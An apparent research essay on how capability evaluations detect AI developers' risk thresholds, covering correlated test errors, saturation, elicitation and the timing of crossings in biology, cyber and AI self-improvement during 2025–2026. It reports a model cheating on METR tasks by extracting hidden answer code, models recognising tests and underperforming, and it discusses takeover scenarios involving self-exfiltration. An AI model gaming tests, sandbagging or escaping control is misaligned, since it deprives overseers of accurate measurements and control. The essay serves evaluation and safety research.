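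The chance of missing the crossing is much higher if the evaluators run out of hard tests. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never noticing the crossing becomes e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 41%, for the weaker set and 9% for the stronger set. If the threshold lies well into the poorly tested range, the chance of missing it is more than 80% for both sets.

The same formula applies to an early-warning threshold. If the warning threshold is one unit below the capability threshold, the tests have a 1 − e^(−k) chance of triggering a warning before the system crosses the capability threshold. That chance is 86% for the stronger set of tests and 39% for the weaker one. The lead time implied by a gap in difficulty is therefore a best case, which holds only if the tests detect the ability as soon as a model has it.

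Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for higher levels. If evaluators build tests only for the current level, systems can advance beyond the range of those tests when progress is faster than expected. Evaluators who test only for the threshold may see no sign of danger until a system has reached it. Competition makes both problems worse because it gives companies a reason to spend less on new tests. In one simulation, early spending kept estimates accurate for a while, but systems then advanced beyond what the tests could measure, and the estimates fell far below the actual level of danger just past the threshold.

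These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that their sensitivity would be hard to infer. The single scale is also a strong assumption, because it treats all dangerous abilities as perfectly correlated. Bova and colleagues leave open how to link several related estimates of danger.

The model also assumes that failing the harder tests doesn't change a system's chance of passing an easier one, so each additional test reduces the chance of a miss. Five tests that each have a 50% chance of detecting an ability will all miss it only 3% of the time if their misses are independent. Suppose instead that a common fault, such as poor prompting, disables all five tests 20% of the time, and that each test otherwise has a 62.5% chance of detecting the ability. Each test still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all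 five miss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁵, or 21%.

### Why many tests may count as few

The same problem affects estimates that average several tests. If each of n tests estimates the same ability with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two tests correlate at r, the error variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m tests with independent errors, the variance is σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of tests:

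m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five tests with an error correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent tests. Adding more tests with the same error correlation r raises this number toward 1/r, but never above it.

| Correlation of errors | Five tests | Ten tests | Unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

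Two tests with independent errors are more informative than any number of tests whose errors correlate at 0.7. A developer with four multiple-choice biology tests would probably learn more from one laboratory exercise than from a fifth multiple-choice test.

The formula comes from decision analysis. Clemen and Winkler studied what a decision-maker gains by consulting several sources whose errors are related, and found that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low" (*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, 1985). *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains that they obtained the equivalent number of independent experts in the same way, by setting the two error variances equal.

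Clemen and Winkler's result concerns correlated errors, not correlated scores. Two perfect biology tests would have perfectly correlated scores because both would measure the same ability without error. An imperfect test's score is the model's true ability plus an error. If ability has a variance of 3 and each error a variance of 1, independent errors give a correlation of 0.75 between scores, and five tests count as five independent tests. If the errors correlate at 0.7, the scores correlate at 0.925, and the same five tests count as only 1.3. We therefore can't work out how many independent tests a set of benchmarks counts as from Epoch AI's median of 0.73 alone.

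What counts as an error depends on what the evaluators want to know. If they use general benchmarks to estimate biology skill, all those benchmarks share an error, which is the model's residual in biology (the difference between its biology skill and what its general ability predicts). Adding more general benchmarks doesn't remove this error, so much of the spread in biology scores remains unexplained.

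To measure how tests' errors correlate, researchers need something more trustworthy to compare the tests with. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) made such a comparison for AI models that judge text. Nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on questions that 100 people had also answered. The nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.44 by Clemen and Winkler's formula. Evaluators who use a panel of AI models to grade answers to biology or cyber tests may face a similar loss. For dangerous capabilities, there are few reliable measures to compare tests with, so nobody can calculate the effective number of independent tests with much confidence.

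### Faults that affect many tests at once

#### Saturation

Tests of similar difficulty stop being informative at about the same time. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, an increase in ability from 142 to 148 raises the expected score from 35% to 65%. An increase from 160 to 166 raises it from 95% to 98.5%. Each six-point gain in ability represents about five months of progress, but a few flawed questions could easily hide the second. A developer with ten such benchmarks would see scores on all ten flatten together and might mistake this for a slowdown in progress. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends replacing tests once they no longer separate new models from old ones.

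#### Weak elicitation

If evaluators use the same prompts and tools for every test, a weakness in those prompts or tools lowers every score. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, the same model scored about 33% with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong. On a test with a slope of 0.2, that difference equals six ECI points, so poor elicitation could eliminate a five-month warning.

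Elicitation also keeps improving after a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum notes that, months later, users may find ways to elicit abilities that evaluators could not elicit at launch. It suggests that developers leave room for this in their estimates or give each test result an expiry date. Otherwise, a model can cross a threshold while the developer is testing its successor.

#### Cheating on tasks

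In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model often exploited flaws in the tests or used methods that the tasks did not allow. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

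| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would equal about a year and a half of progress. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

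METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach the level OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement.

This is a reasonable use of correlation, because a model with ordinary scores on many other tests is unlikely to be more than a year ahead on one. But METR's own test had been the best chance of discovering an exception, which the trend cannot reveal. The other scores came from the developer, and the model may have cheated on some of those tests too. Using them to replace a failed test is therefore safer when reaching the threshold would take a large lead over the trend than when a small lead would be enough.

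#### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. If it deliberately performed badly, its scores in biology, cyber and AI research could all fall together, even if the tests had nothing else in common. Models may also get better at recognising tests as they become more capable in general. The tests would then become less sensitive, in Bova and colleagues' terms, as the danger they are meant to detect increased.

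In its 2025 report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum did not yet regard unprompted underperformance as a significant risk, though some developers had begun to cross-check models' answers and analyse their reasoning. METR observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators now need deeper access to models' internal workings, because a model's awareness of being tested can undermine the tests.

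## How correlation changes the timing of threshold crossings

Even with perfect tests, a developer would not know in advance how many thresholds its next model would cross. Suppose it has set thresholds in biology, chemistry, cyberattack, persuasion and AI research, and thinks the next model has a 20% chance of crossing each one. On average, it should expect one crossing. But that average could come from five releases that each cross one threshold, or from four releases that cross none and a fifth that crosses all five. The correlation between domains determines which pattern is closer to the truth.

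### A one-factor model

Suppose an AI model's ability in domain i has a general part and a specific part:

Aᵢ = λᵢG + Uᵢ

G is the AI model's general capability, and Aᵢ is its ability in domain i. The loading, λᵢ, is how much Aᵢ rises with each point of G. The domain term, Uᵢ, is the part of Aᵢ that G does not explain. The model crosses the threshold when Aᵢ exceeds a set level, Tᵢ.

Epoch AI explains its specialised indices with the example of a model that has an index of 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall, because it does less well on other benchmarks. With a loading of 1, the model's domain term in mathematics is +5.

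Treating a threshold as crossed at a single point is a simplification. Performance rises smoothly with ability on Epoch AI's logistic curve, so evaluators have to choose a point for Tᵢ, such as the ability at which a model succeeds half the time.

Before a release, the developer knows neither G nor the domain terms, but it can forecast them. Let g be the error in its forecast of general capability and u the error in its forecast of a domain term. If all these errors are independent and every loading is 1, the surprises in any two domains have a correlation of

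r = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(u))

Correlations between benchmarks across past models follow a formula of the same form, but with different variances. Among models from several years, general capability might have a standard deviation of 10 ECI points and each domain term a standard deviation of 4, which gives a correlation between domains of 100/116, or 0.86. For the next model, the developer may be able to forecast general capability with a standard error of 3 points. If the standard error for each domain term is still 4, the forecast errors for different domains have a correlation of 9/25, or 0.36. Knowing that its models are usually strong in biology and weak in chemistry might help the developer reduce the domain standard error to 2 points, which would raise the correlation to 9/13, or 0.69.

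The correlation across past models is 0.86 in both cases, so the developer can't use it to determine whether to expect 0.36 or 0.69. That depends on the source of the developer's uncertainty. Uncertainty about the size of the next training run or its release date adds to g because both affect every domain. Uncertainty about how well a new set of hacking exercises will work adds mostly to u. A developer could estimate r by recording a forecast for each domain before every release and correlating the errors. The 2025 forecasts were too high for software engineering and too low for cyber, which suggests that errors in different domains don't always go in the same direction, but two benchmarks in one year are too few to estimate r.

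### Five thresholds with a 20% chance each

The table shows how many of the five thresholds the next model would cross at three levels of correlation. The numbers are illustrative. They assume normally distributed surprises and the same correlation between every pair of domains.

| Thresholds crossed | Independent surprises | Correlation of 0.7 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 59% | 80% |
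| One | 41% | 15% | 0% |
| Two | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Three or four | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| All five | 0.03% | 5% | 20% |
| At least one | 67% | 41% | 20% |
| Expected number | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the outer columns, independent surprises give a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of no crossing and a 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, chance of five. With perfect correlation, the model crosses all five thresholds or none.

The middle column takes more work. If a model has a 20% chance of crossing a threshold, the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations above the forecast. Now suppose we already know the general surprise, which is z standard deviations. Only the domain surprises remain uncertain, and they are independent, so the model crosses each threshold with a probability of

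p = Φ((√r × z − 0.84) / √(1 − r))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. For r = 0.7, this gives:

| General capability | Chance of crossing a given threshold | At least one | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 6% | 27% | almost 0% |
| One standard deviation above | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 94% | almost 100% | 72% |

Averaging over every possible general surprise, weighted by how likely each is, gives the 41% and 5% in the first table.

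Correlation therefore makes a model less likely to cross at least one threshold, but more likely to cross several at once. A model with ordinary general capability rarely crosses a threshold, because it would have to be far better than expected in one domain. A model whose general capability is much higher than expected crosses several together. The expected number of crossings stays at one because it is the sum of the individual crossing probabilities, which correlation does not change.

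When a model crosses at least one threshold, it crosses 1.5 on average if surprises are independent and 2.4 if they correlate at 0.7. A developer with enough staff to prepare safeguards in only two domains at a time would be understaffed for 6% of releases in the first case and 17% in the second. The developer would also get less practice in the second case, because more releases would trigger no alarm. Even a correlation of 0.3 raises the chance of five crossings to about 0.8%, more than twenty times the chance with independent surprises, while the chance of at least one crossing falls only to 56%.

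In return, the developer learns something about the other domains from each result. At a correlation of 0.7, a confirmed crossing in cyber raises the chance of a crossing in biology from 20% to 56%. A finding that the model is below the cyber threshold lowers it to 11%. If the surprises were independent, the chance would stay at 20% either way. Cyber tests are often quicker than biology tests, so a developer could use an early cyber result to decide how urgently it needs the biology one.

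### Distances between thresholds

If the five chances are equal, all five thresholds are equally far from the forecast, in standard deviations. Suppose instead that the chances are 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The expected number of crossings is still one. With perfect correlation, the model has a 40% chance of crossing at least one threshold but only a 5% chance of crossing all five. It also has to cross them in a fixed order, from most likely to least likely.

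To see how such distances turn into dates, the first equation can be rearranged. The model crosses threshold i when its general capability exceeds

(Tᵢ − Uᵢ) / λᵢ

This puts every threshold on the same general scale. In the simplest case, the loadings are 1 and the domain terms are 0. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best models would cross thresholds at 160, 161, 162, 163 and 164 within three and a half months. Thresholds at 160, 168, 176, 184 and 192 would take more than two years. In both cases, progress is smooth and the domains are perfectly correlated.

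A domain term of +5 brings a crossing forward by about four months. A high loading also brings it forward when the threshold is still some way above current ability. For example, if cyber ability rises by 1.5 points for each point of general ability, it will reach a threshold 12 points above its current level after general ability rises by only 8 points.

Thresholds that sound far apart can be close on this scale. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. Suppose one threshold is completing tasks that take a person a week of work, and the next is completing tasks that take a month. The second is about two doublings, or 10 points, above the first, so it would be crossed less than nine months later.

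These distances are less certain than the order of the thresholds. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the spacing of ECI scores comes partly from Epoch AI's choice of a logistic curve. Another curve might fit the benchmark data equally well but space the models differently. The essay finds that the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so the ranking alone preserves the broad pattern. But a developer needs the distances to know whether two crossings will be four months apart or eight.

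### Releases that cross several thresholds

Users and most evaluators see only the versions that a developer releases or submits for testing, so they see models improve in steps. If thresholds are s points apart and a release gains j points, it crosses j/s thresholds on average. For example, when thresholds are 2 points apart, a release that gains 2 points crosses one, and a release that gains 6.6 points crosses three or four.

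Epoch AI lists ECI scores for models released up to June 2026. The table shows some of the larger steps, first between models that held the overall record and then between successive flagship models from one company.

| New model | Compared with | Gain in ECI points | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous record | 6.6 | 12 weeks |
| o1 (December 2024) | o1-mini, the previous record | 6.2 | 14 weeks |
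| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 Pro, the previous record | 3.4 | 7 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from Google | 7.3 | about 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, also from Anthropic | 5.9 | 10 weeks |

OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.9, on the same day as o1-mini. If o1-preview counts as the earlier record, the largest step is from o1-mini to o1. After o1, no record in the list beat the previous one by more than 3.4 points, and the median record lasted about seven weeks. An observer of the whole industry would therefore have seen a fairly smooth rise.

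Individual companies' best scores rose less smoothly than the overall record. Google's best score rose by more than twice the largest recent step in the overall record when it released Gemini 3 Pro, because other companies had set new records in the meantime. Most company policies apply to the company's own models, so a safety buffer has to cover these larger steps.

The exact sizes of these steps are uncertain. Epoch AI's intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini overlap, as do those for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds data, and in a different edition, the step from o1-mini to o1 is 6.0 points.

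The two largest steps in the overall record came with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This fits the argument in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that a sudden jump would require an opportunity that appears suddenly, because if more computing hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would probably be using a lot of it already. A new training method can create such an opportunity. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards.

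But part of this speed-up may come from changes in the tests. The essay on measurement notes that many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. These benchmarks separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If the index shifted towards these strengths, it would overstate the new models' gains in general capability. The essay describes its evidence as far from conclusive. If this explanation is right, some of the apparently general surprise in late 2024 was limited to particular domains, and the true correlation between surprises was lower than it appeared.

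High scores in several fields also don't prove that a model improved sharply in all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working exploits. The company's previous leading cyber model scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI says Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. These are the company's own figures. Scores this close to the maximum show that Astra was very strong in both fields, but not how far it exceeded forecasts in either.

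### Gradual progress and sudden danger

So far, sudden crossings have come from close thresholds or large steps. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes sudden jumps in progress from fast but continuous progress. Some people worried about an AI takeover argue that even continuous progress could quickly make AI dangerous.

They argue that ability may rise a little every month, but success at a given task can go from rare to reliable over a narrow range of ability. A takeover might require an AI to copy itself out of its developer's control, persuade people to help it, design a virus and improve its own abilities through AI research. If all these skills depend on general capability, they may become reliable at about the same time, and once the last one does, the AI has every skill the takeover requires.

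#### How steep the curves are

On a logistic curve with slope α, raising the success rate from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/α points of ability. ARC-AGI has one of the steeper curves among the benchmarks discussed here, with a slope of 0.21, and even there the rise takes 21 ECI points, or a year and a half at 14 points a year. Chess, often cited as an example of sudden change, was slower still by this measure. Under the Elo rating system, raising the expected score against an opponent from 10% to 90% takes about 760 points, so a chess program that gained 50 points a year would need about 15 years.

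Proponents also cite AI coding tools, which they say went from somewhat useful with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to able to automate much of software development with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. Epoch AI scores the two models at 141.8 and 149.6. Anthropic released several models between them, including Claude Opus 4 at 143.1, Opus 4.1 at 144.3 and Sonnet 4.5 at 146.9. An evaluator with a good coding test would therefore have had at least three chances to detect the improvement before Opus 4.5, though users may have experienced the change as sudden.

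Long tasks have somewhat steeper curves. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a success rate that follows the ARC-AGI curve, and an attempt fails if any step fails. A model must complete each step 89% of the time to succeed at the whole task 10% of the time, and 99.5% of the time to succeed 90% of the time. Going from 10% to 90% on the whole task therefore takes 15 points, or about 13 months, compared with 21 points and 18 months for a single step. Adding more steps never shortens this range by more than about 30% relative to a single step, because each further gain in reliability takes more ability than the last.

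In the same calculation, the model completes half of the individual steps about 16 points, or nearly 14 months, before it completes half of its attempts at the whole task. Evaluators who test the steps separately could therefore see the danger long before an attempt succeeds. In practice, however, failures may not be independent, models can recover from errors, and some steps are much harder than others. Sudden danger is most plausible where a single missing skill blocks the whole task and nobody has tested for that skill.

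#### Harms that need several capabilities

When a harm requires several capabilities, correlation makes it more likely that a single model will have them all. In the example with five thresholds, a correlation of 0.7 lowers the chance that the next model crosses at least one from 67% to 41%, but raises the chance that it crosses all five from 0.03% to 5%.

Correlation among capabilities shortens the time between the first warning and the last crossing. Suppose a takeover would require four capabilities, each expected in 24 months with a standard deviation of 6 months. If their arrival times are independent, the first arrives after about 18 months on average and the last after about 30. At a correlation of 0.7, the first arrives just before month 21 on average and the last just after month 27. All four are therefore in place about three months sooner, and the gap between the first and last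 falls from about twelve months to about seven.

One capability might still arrive much later than the others, but proponents reply that the delay may not help, because the others will have kept improving. If AI research skill came 18 months late, persuasion could have gained another 21 points by then, and the AI would go from lacking one essential skill to having a very strong set of skills.

This is right about how abrupt the change would be, but a late component does not make AI more dangerous at any given date. If persuasion improves at the same rate in two worlds, but AI research skill arrives on time in one and 18 months late in the other, persuasion is equally strong in both at month 18. The only difference is that the first world has had the complete set for 18 months. A delay could make matters worse only indirectly, for example if people came to trust the incomplete systems and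 gave them more access.

#### What people could do with the time

The opposing view is that staggered arrival gives people time to study each capability and build defences. Cyber offers some support for this view, since Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview let selected organisations fix weaknesses in their own software. If the model had gained equally dangerous skills in biology and AI research in the same release, the company would have had to divide its attention. But cyber is a favourable case, because defenders can use the same skill as attackers to find weaknesses. It is less clear what defences people would build if a model became extremely persuasive.

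People also disagree about how much they can learn from an AI with only some of the relevant skills. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, another LessWrong post, quotes an exchange about this. One side holds that AIs that can take over differ crucially from AIs that cannot, however gradual the progress between them. The other side replies that it therefore matters whether researchers could have observed the same problems in weaker models if they had looked harder. If they could, skills that arrive early give researchers a chance to find and fix those problems. If an AI behaves differently only once it is able to take over, studying weaker ones could give false reassurance. Better capability tests would not settle this, because the disagreement is about how an AI would use its abilities.

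The argument from staggered arrival also depends on somebody noticing each capability when it arrives. Developers test for the dangers they have thought of, and a model might acquire a harmful skill for which nobody has set a threshold. An unexpectedly large jump in general capability would at least give developers a reason to look for such a skill.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, quoted in the same post, considers sudden large leaps in intelligence unlikely but accepts that progress could become very fast, over months or years. The threshold for AI research skill is therefore especially important, because crossing it could bring every remaining threshold sooner. At 14 points a year, moving from one threshold to another 10 points higher takes almost nine months. If AI systems doing research made progress four times as fast, it would take about two months.

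## When developers' thresholds were crossed in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its first threshold for AI research skill. By then, OpenAI had also reported crossings in biology and cyberattack, and Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards against its models helping with weapons. The dates of these decisions give a first idea of how far apart thresholds fall in practice, but several mark when a company stopped being sure that a model was below a threshold, rather than when the model crossed it.

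OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. All of Anthropic's models before May 2025 had the baseline protections, ASL-2. The next level, ASL-3, adds stronger protections against misuse and theft of model weights. The table lists the main findings from these two companies.

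| Date | Model | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | ASL-3 safeguards, because of possible help with weapons | Not ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High in biology and chemistry | Not ruled out |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High in cyber | Not ruled out |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release (OpenAI) | Critical in cyber | Not ruled out |
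| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical in cyber | Shown in tests |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | High in AI self-improvement | Judged reached |

### What a precautionary finding dates

Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates Anthropic's announcement to 22 May 2025. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but its policy required them for any model that the company could not show to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. The May date therefore marks when Anthropic lost confidence that its strongest model was safely below the threshold. A model that could really help someone build a weapon may have come months later, or earlier if the tests missed something.

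A precautionary rating can stay unresolved for more than a year. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025. Fourteen months later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still called the rating precautionary and noted that laboratory trials might change it. The rating rests partly on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, each with a pass mark based on human experts' scores.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
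|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI uses the scores in the last column, by which Astra passed three of the four tests. If refusals counted as wrong answers, Astra would have passed only two, because its pass on tacit knowledge depends entirely on how refusals, worth 16 of the 60 questions, are counted. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests Astra passed are close to saturation. On the third, in virology, OpenAI's o3 had already cleared the same mark in 2025.

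On 7 August 2026, after a few days of promising results from the unfinished Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a crossing of its Critical threshold for cyber skill. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the threshold. The two announcements were 25 days apart, compared with a gap of at least fourteen months between the same stages in biology. Much of the difference arises because cyber tests are much quicker than laboratory trials.

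### How much the positive findings prove

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. Because Astra might have seen an older exploit benchmark in training, OpenAI built a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

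This is much stronger evidence than a pass on a written test. But it covers only one browser and one operating system, not "many" systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far the result would carry over to others. Later results from GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, make that judgement look reasonable. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the model helped researchers write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, and find 81 serious new flaws in Firefox. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical too, but results from a later, specialised model cannot confirm what Astra could do in September.

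The November finding on AI self-improvement is harder to assess. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reviews OpenAI's five tests, which include diagnosing failed experiments, writing fast code for OpenAI's own chips and reducing the time it takes to train a small language model. He describes a huge jump on the training test, but thinks the tests give a good enough picture only when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

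OpenAI's records of internal use show a more gradual change. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats the report's caution that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

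People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. The High threshold therefore falls within a gradual shift in who does the work, and these figures don't identify November as the month when it changed.

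The November date also applies only to released models. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it had deployed externally, so an internal model may have reached the level earlier.

### Intervals between crossings

The next table uses each date as given. The last column converts each interval into general progress, assuming 14 ECI points a year, Epoch AI's figure for the recent rate for the best models.

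| OpenAI's findings | Interval | Equivalent general progress |
|---|---|---|
| High in biology to High in cyber | about 7 months | 8 points |
| High in cyber to Critical in cyber | about 7 months | 8 points |
| Critical in cyber to High in self-improvement | 11 weeks | 3 points |
| High in biology to High in self-improvement | 16 months | 19 points |

Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 because of weapons risks. Ten and a half months later, in April 2026, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber skills. This sequence is harder to compare because the second decision, which concerned who could use the model, is at best a rough counterpart to OpenAI's cyber ratings.

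Within each domain, the two companies acted within months of each other. OpenAI's biology finding came about two months after Anthropic's. In cyber, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months after OpenAI's first High rating and almost five months before OpenAI's first Critical rating. These gaps were mostly shorter than the gaps between domains at either company. This may be because the leading companies progress at a similar pace, while a cyber threshold takes more general capability to reach than a biology threshold. Imitation may also explain it, since a company would find it awkward to claim that its model needs no stronger safeguards for biology after a competitor with a similar model has announced them.

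#### Joint, staggered or unequal

No OpenAI release in the table was the first to reach thresholds in two categories, so the recorded crossings were staggered, but this is weak evidence against correlation. Suppose OpenAI made ten major releases over those 16 months and each of its three High findings was equally likely to come with any of them, independently of the others. All three would come with different releases 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). Perfectly correlated capabilities would also produce separate crossings if the thresholds were eight or more points apart and each release gained fewer than eight.

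Changes within a single release are more informative because they do not depend on where OpenAI put its thresholds. Astra's cyber skills improved enough on those of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, that OpenAI rated them Critical instead of High. thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the earlier models fell short of Critical. Astra improved much less over Sol on the tests OpenAI uses for Critical skill in biological design.

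| Biological design test | Pass mark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which animals' cells a coronavirus can enter | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

OpenAI found that Astra also fell well short of the pass mark on a fourth test, about how viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together. These results suggest that the staggered timing is partly real, and that cyber skill advanced while biological design stayed nearly level. But the biology tests may be insensitive, as WeirdML is among general benchmarks. Three of the four are also new, and OpenAI set their pass marks provisionally, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts.

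Such scores can be misleading, as one of the replaced tests shows. Models had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored 0%. OpenAI retired the test partly because some intermediate versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a software variable.

The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra conflict. OpenAI's own tests indicate little further progress, but thezvi reports that one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. His best guess is that the model recognised some of the tests and performed below its ability. If he is right, the apparent gap between cyber and biology may partly reflect how the model behaved in tests.

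OpenAI released a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on the same day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models are Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High in self-improvement. On OpenAI's own version of the ECI, thezvi found only a very small gap between them. A developer using that index alone would have had little reason to rate them differently. Either self-improvement depends on something the index doesn't measure, or the threshold happens to fall in the small gap between the two models.

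Weak models provide the easiest evidence for a common cause. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) rates a 32-billion-parameter coding model as "moderate", below Meta's higher-risk thresholds, both in cyber and in chemistry and biology. The model solved 10 of 40 Cybench challenges and fully compromised none of ten practice machines. Meta based the rating on a comparison with three existing open models and did not retrain the model for harmful tasks, so the rating is better evidence of how the model compares with those three than of its maximum ability.

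The record is consistent with a shared trend across domains, thresholds of unequal difficulty, and some uneven progress between domains, but it is not enough to separate these causes with any confidence. Five of the six findings come from one company, and two of those five concern the same model and threshold. Biology came before cyber at both companies, but their orders would match half the time by chance. Google DeepMind has its own thresholds and warning tests, and its dates could support or contradict the pattern. The precautionary dates add further error, because a delay of a few months in one domain could close most of the gap to the next.

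### Whether the intervals left enough time

OpenAI issued public warnings shortly before it first classified models as High in biology and cyber. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and about a month later it treated one as High. *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, in Infosecurity Magazine, covered a cyber warning that came about two months before the first High rating in that area.

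The best score on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The public had less than four weeks between the first warning about Critical cyber skill and Astra's release on 3 September.

Few developers report how long their safeguards took to build. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on ASL-3 safeguards when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them, because it expected that near-future models might. Starting early let the company apply the safeguards on the day it released Opus 4, without first determining whether the model needed them.

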